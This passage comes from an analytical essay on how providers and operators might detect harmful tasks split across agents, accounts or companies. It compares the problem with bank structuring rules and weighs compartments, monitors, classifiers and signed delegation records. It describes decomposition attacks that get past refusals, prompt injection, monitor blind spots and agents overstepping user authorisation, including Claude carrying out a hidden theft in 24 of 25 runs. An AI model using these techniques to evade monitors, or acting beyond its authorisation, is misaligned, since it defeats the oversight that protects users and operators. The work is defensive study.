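This protects a bank's clients well, but it makes wrong flags harder to correct. In the example of a million accounts, most flags were wrong, and a reviewer who sees only a flag's category and severity can't tell which ones without the customer's help. An honest customer has good reason to help, but if the customer is the suspect, it would be holding the evidence against itself.

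Separate storage also makes it harder to link requests from different customers. OpenAI names coordination between accounts as one of the risks it wants to detect. But if one friend works at a bank and the other at an insurer, their requests are stored separately, and somebody has to compare the signals from both stores to link them.

Providers can also study their records without staff reading individual conversations. Anthropic's Clio, introduced in 2024, uses a model to summarise conversations, groups the summaries by subject and shows analysts a description of each group. It leaves out groups with too few users to protect privacy. C# Corner's *Safeguarding Claude* describes a related method in which Anthropic combines summaries of many interactions to find large-scale harms such as influence operations.

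These methods suit misuse that leaves a pattern across many accounts. Two friends who each asked one question would probably not appear in Clio at all, because its privacy rule hides groups that small.

### Sharing between companies

Users can also divide their work between providers, as the Chinese app studio in Anthropic's reports did. Each company then has only part of the records, however long it keeps them.

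The largest AI companies share some information through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. According to the Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), its members signed a voluntary agreement in March 2025, and the participants are Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They can share information about weaknesses in models, threats to models and dangerous capabilities, but recipients may use it only to make AI safer and more secure.

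According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*, the first year's exchanges included collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, and the forum plans to try sharing with companies outside its membership. These exchanges help a company recognise known methods. The agreement also covers possible threat actors, which could help a company recognise known suspects. Sharing information helps much less with a user whose requests all look harmless, because no company would have a reason to report them to the others.

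To link such requests, companies would have to compare the records of people nobody suspects. They may be closest to doing this to detect unauthorized *distillation* (training a model on another model's answers), where they have a commercial interest. A competitor that distills a model without permission needs many answers that look ordinary one at a time. Roya News' *Rare alliance between major U.S. artificial intelligence companies* reports that American AI companies share information to detect this and identify who is responsible. A misuser who needs only a few answers leaves a much smaller trace.

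The Frontier Model Forum warns that sharing quickly loses its value if companies fear regulators, lawsuits or a loss of competitive advantage. It had to design its legal arrangements to comply with antitrust law, which restricts cooperation between competitors. If six companies shared a list of banned customers, one company's mistake could shut a person or small business out of most of the best models at once. Any such list would need an appeals process that covers all six companies.

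### Control over how people use answers

If a provider can control where the answers are combined, it doesn't need to know who will combine them. In the payroll example, the firm could let the accountant build the annual report inside the payroll system. The system would use both totals to produce the table, check that the table didn't reveal anyone's salary, and release only the table. Neither the accountant nor anyone else who claimed to be preparing a report would need the separate figures.

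Sun and colleagues say their proof does not cover measures such as restricted tools, sandboxes and controlled release. Trustworthy records of what a program did with an answer would be new evidence, because they aren't computed from the request. An agent that works inside the provider's systems can produce such records, and the provider can limit which tools the agent uses and which results leave those systems.

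AI companies already have much of this machinery, but they built it mainly to contain agents. The container in which Claude's chat service runs code, for example, doesn't stop the user from copying the result. Providers have even less control over an ordinary chatbot's answers, because the user can read them and write them down. To prevent that, a provider would have to give users finished work instead of answers on certain subjects, which would make the model useless on those subjects to a student who wants to understand the steps.

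It would also tie customers to the provider's own tools. Ansari observes that much of an agent's ability now comes from the software around the model, which other companies often write. If a provider allowed sensitive work only inside its own environment, it would gain some control over misuse and a considerable advantage over those companies. A reasonable compromise would be to require a controlled environment only for a few dangerous subjects.

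Ansari rates 20 ways of governing models in use and finds that some commercial technology already exists for 15 of them. These 15 are ready only if the company offering the model cooperates and the user has low or medium capability. None of the 20 is adequate against a company backed by a determined state. People who misuse models can also run open ones on their own computers, where no provider checks their identity or keeps records of their use.

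### Banks and split deposits

Banks have dealt with a similar problem for decades. American law requires them to verify their customers' identities and report any customer who deposits or withdraws more than $10,000 in cash in a day. Some people split a large sum into smaller deposits to avoid the report, which is called *structuring*. Since 1987, according to GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), a bank has had to add up a day's cash transactions if it knows they are by or for the same person. If a café owner deposits $6,000 in cash in the morning and $5,000 in the afternoon, the bank has to report $11,000.

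A bank must also file a suspicious activity report if a pattern of deposits seems designed to avoid the rule. According to the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright's summary of official guidance, a bank need not report deposits merely because they are near $10,000. The café owner, for example, may simply take about $9,500 a day. The bank needs some reason to suspect that the customer is avoiding the rule, and its monitoring should look for deposits split across days and institutions.

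FinCEN, the US Treasury agency that collects these reports, received 21.5 million on large cash transactions and 4.8 million on suspicious activity in one year, according to its *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). Investigators never look at most of the cash reports. GAO found that law enforcement agencies had used FinCEN's main search system to open about 5.4 per cent of those filed from 2014 to 2023.

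| Measure of usefulness | Figure |
|---|---|
| Cash reports from 2014–2023 that agencies opened through FinCEN's main system | 5.4% |
| New tax-crime investigations in 2025 that began with a bank report | 11.7% |
| New tax-crime investigations in 2025 whose main subject had at least one report on file | 88.6% |
| Suspicious activity reports in 2025 that mentioned sharing between institutions | 1.4% |

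The reports seem more useful for adding to an investigation than for starting one. The 88.6 per cent figure probably exaggerates this, because people who commit tax crimes often handle a lot of cash and would have reports on file anyway. Still, tax agency investigators searched the reports in 94 per cent of their cases, which suggests they expect to find something. An AI company's records might be similar, with little to distinguish a split task until someone has another reason to suspect the user.

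Reporting is also expensive. The law firm Orrick (2026) describes a letter in which members of Congress put the cost of complying with the law at $59 billion a year. The Cato Institute (2026), a think tank critical of the law, counts more than 28.7 million reports of all kinds in fiscal 2025. That is roughly $2,000 per report, although the $59 billion also covers work such as identity checks and staff training.

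Part of the problem is that the $10,000 limit has not changed since the government set it in 1972. Adjusted for inflation, it would have been about $72,880 in 2023. According to GAO, a limit that rose with inflation would have cut the number of cash reports by at least 90 per cent in every year since 2014. In July 2026, members of both parties urged FinCEN to raise the limit (Roland, 2026, *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties*). An AI company will probably face the same pressure to keep rules that flag too many people, because an unnecessary report is easier to defend than a missed crime.

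Banks also mistakenly group unrelated people together, as happened under the policy that added up requests across all accounts. Some banks told GAO that the rules for combining transactions were unclear, and some police agencies said that large combined reports about unrelated people were no use to them.

Banks have better legal tools for linking related activity than AI companies do. Through FinCEN, investigators can ask nearly 14,000 financial institutions whether they hold accounts for a named suspect. In 2025 they asked about 6,883 people and organisations and received 64,259 positive answers. Investigators need credible evidence against a suspect before they ask, which protects other customers' privacy fairly well. More than 7,200 institutions have also registered to share information with one another but, judging by the 1.4 per cent in the table, voluntary sharing contributes to few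 reports even though the law permits it.

### Where the comparison fails

Money is much easier to add up than information. The café owner's two deposits total $11,000 whatever they were for, and the bank compares that sum with a fixed limit. An AI provider has no common unit for measuring a paragraph of biology and a piece of code, so it has to judge what someone could do with both.

Splitting bank deposits to avoid a report is also illegal in itself, even if the money was earned legally. People routinely split their work into separate questions for good reasons, so a law against doing that would make most AI users offenders. An AI provider therefore has to find evidence of a harmful purpose, while a bank needs only evidence that the customer was trying to avoid the report.

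Bank records are also less intimate than chatbot conversations. A deposit slip shows a name, a date and a sum, while a month of conversations may include details of an illness, a divorce and a half-finished novel. If AI companies kept and shared conversations as readily as banks report cash, they would expose far more about their customers, most of whom would be innocent.

Banks can sometimes recover stolen money after the crime. In 2025, victims and institutions reported over $362.6 million in stolen funds to FinCEN's rapid response programme. Its partners froze $182.2 million of that, about half, and returned $95.5 million to victims. By contrast, once the two friends have both totals, the payroll firm can close their accounts, but they will still know the manager's salary.

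## Where compartments and monitoring conflict

The letting agency is safer when each worker can open only one branch's records. The payroll firm can protect the manager's salary only if someone notices that one party is collecting both totals. An operator who wants both kinds of protection faces this argument:

1. Containment narrows what each worker can see.
2. Recognising a harmful purpose takes a wide view of the task.
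3. Therefore a well-contained worker is a poor judge of what its work is for.

The conclusion is mostly right, although both premises are too simple.

### Hiding data and hiding the purpose

A compartment can limit a worker's tools, permissions or information, but only limits on information make it harder for the worker to recognise a harmful purpose. Telling a worker the purpose of its job often weakens security only slightly. The agents that proved Fermat's Last Theorem had no internet access, but all of them could read the final theorem. The letting agency can tell a scheduling worker that a tenant's boiler has broken without giving it the tenant's bank details or any means of paying anyone.

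Sometimes the purpose is itself the secret, as with the surprise party or the atomic bomb. A worker also learns only the purpose the coordinator chooses to state. A well-informed worker might notice an honest coordinator's mistake, but a harmful coordinator can lie about the purpose.

### What a judge needs to see

Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026) tested the argument fairly directly in *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security*. They gave AI agents harmful tasks in a web browser, on a desktop and in a coding environment. They kept the wording of each task the same and changed how the agents shared the work. On 100 browser tasks, a single agent using GPT-4o, a model from 2024, completed 10 per cent. Teams in which a coordinator divided the work between two to four specialists completed 27 to 38 per cent. The figure was 5 per cent when the coordinator handed everything to one worker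 and 7 per cent in a team whose members could all see the goal.

Stronger models completed far fewer harmful tasks. GPT-5.4 completed at most 3 per cent of the harmful browser tasks and none of the coding ones, however the team was organised. But at least one agent in each team still received the whole harmful request and could refuse it, so these results don't show that a strong model judges well when it sees only a narrow part of a task. In DecompBench, where the models received only harmless-looking parts, models as recent as GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 completed at least 43 per cent of the split tasks.

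The researchers' online summary, *Architecture matters for multi agent security*, raises the opposite possibility, that splitting a task adds checkpoints, one of which may detect the harm. The coding tests give this some support. With three specialists, refusals at the planning stage fell from 84 to 14 per cent of tasks, while refusals by the workers rose from 3 to 39 per cent, making up for about half of the refusals lost at the planning stage.

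Giving every agent the team's full history didn't reliably help. It consistently reduced harm in only one of the six combinations of environment and team layout that Hagag and colleagues tried. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* offers a possible explanation. Its researchers took 43 tasks that Claude 4.5 Sonnet had refused when working alone but had carried out as a worker in a team. They ran the tasks again with three different instructions:

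| What Claude received | Tasks in which it did harm, of 43 |
|---|---|
| The user's original request | 12 |
| A list of all the subtasks together | 34 |
| Claude's own guess at the request, based on that list | 37 |

The experiment didn't test misuse, because the users meant no harm and the danger came from something the agent encountered, such as a phishing email. But it shows that even a complete set of parts can lack the detail that made the whole task look dangerous. The researchers chose tasks on which the model had already failed when the work was split, so the difference would probably be smaller in a random sample.

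The original request is therefore more useful to a judge than a longer record. The coordinator has that request, and how it delegates seems to affect whether it detects a problem. In the same paper, a coordinator that had to assign each job as one piece refused 15 of 80 dangerous tasks, compared with 5 when it assigned the job in many small steps. An operator could require the coordinator to write out a whole plan before delegating anything, but this would not address misuse in which the user is the coordinator.

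### What a narrow worker can still judge

A narrow view can even help a reviewer. Lecture slides from UT Austin recommend giving a reviewer a fresh context, because a reviewer that didn't choose a design can find fault with it without contradicting itself. This is a good way to find mistakes in a program that sends invoices, but it won't show whether the invoices should be sent at all.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, suggests another approach, in which Claude imagines 1,000 people sending the same message and chooses the best policy for responding to all of them. Anthropic thinks this may help when a user splits a harmful task into innocent-looking parts. A worker could refuse a part that would be catastrophic if one sender in a million misused it, without guessing this sender's purpose.

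By the same reasoning, Claude should answer most requests that could be parts of a split task. If 1,000 people ask for an office's total pay, nearly all of them have an ordinary reason. Anthropic accepts that Claude will sometimes get such cases wrong and tells it not to act as if it were the last line of defence.

### A judge that isn't the worker

An operator can keep the worker model uninformed and have another model judge its work. Claude Code does this in auto mode, where a classifier decides whether to allow actions that the user would otherwise have to approve. Anthropic made auto mode the default on its Pro, Max and Team plans in August 2026, according to its article *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*.

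According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the classifier reads only the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, not the agent's explanations or the results its tools return. When Anthropic included those, the classifier became worse at catching actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. When it read only the actions, without the user's messages, it missed the fewest dangerous ones but blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

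In a subagent's session, the coordinator's instruction appears where a user's message would be, so every task looks authorised. Anthropic therefore runs the classifier when the coordinator hands out the work, when it can still compare the subtask with the user's request. This check can stop the work. The classifier runs again when the results come back, in case something the subagent read has hijacked the subagent, but this second check only adds a warning.

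The classifier wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented.

A separate judge is thus a good answer to the argument when the worker is compromised or overeager, but a much weaker one when the problem is misuse, because this judge goes by what the user wants. In an internal exercise, a researcher tricked an Anthropic employee into giving Claude instructions with a theft hidden among them, and Claude carried out the theft in 24 of 25 runs. Anthropic points out that when the instruction comes from the user, a classifier has nothing unusual to detect. A judge meant to catch misuse needs some other standard, and it can't assume that the user's stated purpose is true.

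### Isolation that hides the worker

Isolation can also hide a worker from the people responsible for watching it. Many companies install endpoint detection software, which looks for signs of an attack on each employee's computer. When corporate security teams evaluated Claude Cowork, they asked why this software couldn't inspect what Claude was doing. The virtual machine that isolated Claude from the rest of the computer also blocked the security software, which could detect that a virtual machine was running but not what was happening inside it.

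Anthropic initially let administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, which it conceded was "not the same as live monitoring". Even without the delay, a log can fail to reveal an attack. If planted text has led an agent to send data to an attacker, the log may show only a successful, authorised request. Anthropic also moved locally installed tool connectors out of the virtual machine, partly because they had been harder to audit inside it.

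Anthropic's *Monitor Claude Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry* describes how companies can now stream Cowork events live to their own security tools, including each tool call and whether the user approved it. A shared label connects everything Claude did in response to one prompt, so a security team can follow a job from step to step. Customers on Anthropic's Enterprise plan can also retrieve transcripts of Cowork sessions.

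Current versions leave the text of prompts, answers and tool inputs out of the stream by default. The remaining data can show that Claude opened a file and then sent a message, but not why. An administrator can include the text for sessions that start in the desktop app, but not for those that start on the web or a phone. Including it also gives the company a second copy of any sensitive material its employees gave Claude. The events come from Cowork itself, so they don't give the security teams the independent inspection they had wanted.

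### Trusting a subagent too much

A main agent that sees a subagent's answer may still misjudge it. Anthropic notes that a subagent can shield the main agent from untrusted material, as in the dual-model pattern. But if the main agent trusts the subagent's report more than the original material because it came from another agent, an attacker who fools the subagent also gains the main agent's trust.

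Suppose someone emails the letting agency, pretending to be a landlord, with new bank details for the rent. A coordinator that read the email might notice the odd sender. If a subagent reads the email instead and reports only "landlord's bank details updated", the coordinator doesn't see who sent it.

Anthropic wants Claude to treat a subagent's output as information, not as an instruction. That should help against hidden commands, but not against the false bank details, which are information. A second subagent can check the report if it checks the right thing. In one test in *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (2026), the checking subagent confirmed the wording and position of a change to a file but didn't consider its effect on security.

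### Honest teams that look like misuse

Legitimate multi-agent work can leave almost the same records as a decomposition attack. Anthropic's *Build an orchestration mode* warns developers that a single request can start many subagent conversations. Each conversation contains a narrow request, often with no reason given, and the answers are combined elsewhere.

If the coordinator runs on the same provider's service, the provider may have a conversation that states the whole job. It won't have one if the coordinator is the customer's own program or another company's model. Anthropic found that its servers couldn't distinguish requests sent by Cowork, one of its own products, from those sent by any other program, so it had to put one security check inside the virtual machine, where the origin was known.

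A monitor that treated narrow, unexplained, simultaneous requests as suspicious could have flagged all 999 helpers on the Fermat team. If the provider set the monitor to ignore that pattern, the monitor would also ignore misuse that looked the same. The pattern is therefore weak evidence of either misuse or legitimate work, so the monitor has to assess the answers in combination.

### Four cases

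The effect of splitting a task depends on the coordinator's intentions and on whether a monitor sees the whole task. If an attacker takes over an honest coordinator, the harmful rows of the table apply.

| Coordinator | Monitor of the whole task | What splitting does to the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | No | Reduces the damage that one compromised worker can do, but an attack spread over several workers may go unnoticed |
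| Honest | Yes | Reduces the damage further if the monitor stops attacks early, but the monitor's data becomes a new target |
| Harmful | No | Increases the risk, because each worker sees only a part that looks harmless |
| Harmful | Yes | Increases the risk less, if the monitor recognises the purpose before the user has the last answer needed |

The letting agency knows that its coordinator is meant to be honest, so splitting makes sense with or without a monitor. Whether to add one depends on how sensitive the records are and how well the agency can protect the monitor. An AI provider serves both honest and harmful coordinators and can't stop either from splitting their work, so a monitor of the whole task matters much more to the provider than to the agency.

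The evidence for the last row is also the hardest to apply. Hagag and colleagues tested no monitors, and the monitors that did well in other studies could read a complete conversation. A provider often has no comparably complete record of a task that a user has split.

### Separating seeing from acting

One proposed solution is to give tools only to workers with narrow access and have a monitor without tools watch all of them. In the letting agency, each branch's worker could open that branch's records and send email. The monitor could read what all five workers were asked to do and what they did, but couldn't send anything or open a record. An attacker who took over a worker would then get only one branch's records, and one who took over the monitor would get no tools.

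A monitor without tools still has power if the workers need its approval. An attacker who misled it could get harmful actions approved, so the limits on each worker have to hold even for actions the monitor approves. A misled monitor could also stop legitimate work. After three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in total, Claude Code stops and asks the user what to do. If no user is present, it ends the job.

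The more obvious objection is that the monitor becomes a store of sensitive data. If it keeps copies of all five branches' records, one successful attack can expose everything, as can an attack on a coordinator that can open every store. The agency could have the monitor read actions instead of records and quickly delete what it has read. This needn't make the monitor much less effective, since Anthropic's classifier did better with less to read.

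The agency could also restrict what the monitor can pass on. If the monitor can output only yes or no, each decision reveals at most one bit, so 10,000 decisions could reveal at most 1,250 bytes, or roughly 200 words. That limit doesn't apply if someone steals the monitor's stored data or if the monitor gives reasons for its decisions. Auto mode gives the agent a reason when it blocks an action, which helps the agent find a safer method. If a monitor watched several compartments, those reasons could carry information from one to another.

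A monitor that reads everything will also read every prompt injection. Anthropic's investigators had a similar problem after the phishing exercise. They posted the malicious instructions in the company's Slack to discuss them, and then someone pointed out that some internal agents read Slack. The investigators added a marker to the thread so they would notice if an agent picked up the instructions.

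Auto mode reduces this risk by splitting the reading between two monitors. The classifier that can block actions never receives tool results, which is where hostile text usually arrives. A separate probe scans those results but can only attach a warning. As a result, the classifier sometimes lacks the information to distinguish a job number the agent found in a search from one it made up. This design seems safer than one monitor that reads everything, but it also separates the monitors from each other, so they could miss an attack that shows only in their combined inputs.

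Finally, a provider can monitor only its own traffic, and users can combine answers where no provider can link them. An operator such as the letting agency can record what all its workers do, even if they run on three companies' models. Separating seeing from acting therefore protects an operator against compromised workers better than it protects a provider against misuse.

### Recording where subtasks came from

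A monitor would need less data if every subtask came with a reliable record of who asked for it and why. At present this information tends to get lost as tasks are passed between agents. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a coordinator that summarises the user's task and gives a subagent only part of the description. The subagent then calls a tool with a credential that identifies the software but not the user, so the tool cannot confirm that the user authorised the action.

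Some systems already keep simple records. Anthropic added labels to Claude Code's activity traces to identify each agent and the agent that started it. *MechMath Agent Team* (2026), a system for mathematical research, keeps a ledger of each subtask's description, owner and status. These records help an honest operator reconstruct a job, but they don't prove to an outsider who authorised it.

Several designs use cryptographic signatures to provide that proof. In *AIP* (2026), the person or system that starts a job signs a record of what the agents may do, how much they may spend, how many times they may pass the work on and when the permission expires. Each agent that delegates part of the job adds a signed entry, which must state the purpose and can't widen the permissions. *SentinelAgent* (2026) links each entry to the previous one with a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters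 the earlier entry, and requires the chain to begin with a human user. *AgentCap* (2026) checks every link back to the start, including whether anyone has withdrawn permission, and never relies on an earlier check.

Suppose a branch manager authorises up to £300 for a boiler repair. The scheduling worker's entry might record its task, finding a time for the plumber, and its permission to read the calendar. If the worker then tried to open the tenancy records, a monitor could tell that this didn't fit the entry without reading the manager's conversation or the records.

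A valid chain leaves several gaps. *Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems* (2026) notes that genuine evidence of permission doesn't authenticate the request that carries it. The manager's approval for the boiler could be real and still accompany a request the manager never made. *Bounded Agents* (2026) adds that an action's safety can depend on what has already happened in the session. For example, both payroll totals could come with valid permission. According to *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey of such designs, the Bounded Agents system keeps a session history so it can reject forbidden combinations.

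Records are also unreliable if they contain inaccurate claims. *The Provenance Paradox in Multi-Agent LLM Routing* (2026) discusses systems that assign work based on agents' own reports of their quality. Agents that exaggerate attract more work, so unverified reports can make the choice of agent worse. Another survey, *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), found no benchmark that tests a complete chain of records. Among the systems it reviewed, it found none whose description established that tampering would be detectable. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* describes the preference for preserving the whole chain as an intuition shared by a few early sources, not a settled consensus.

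A signature proves who stated a purpose but doesn't prove that the statement is true. A harmful coordinator could lie about the purpose or submit its requests without linking them. The records would be more useful for clearing honest teams. With a signed chain, the Fermat team's 999 helpers could show they were all working on one stated job, and the provider could judge that job as a whole. But until most honest teams supply such records, a provider can't infer much when records are missing.
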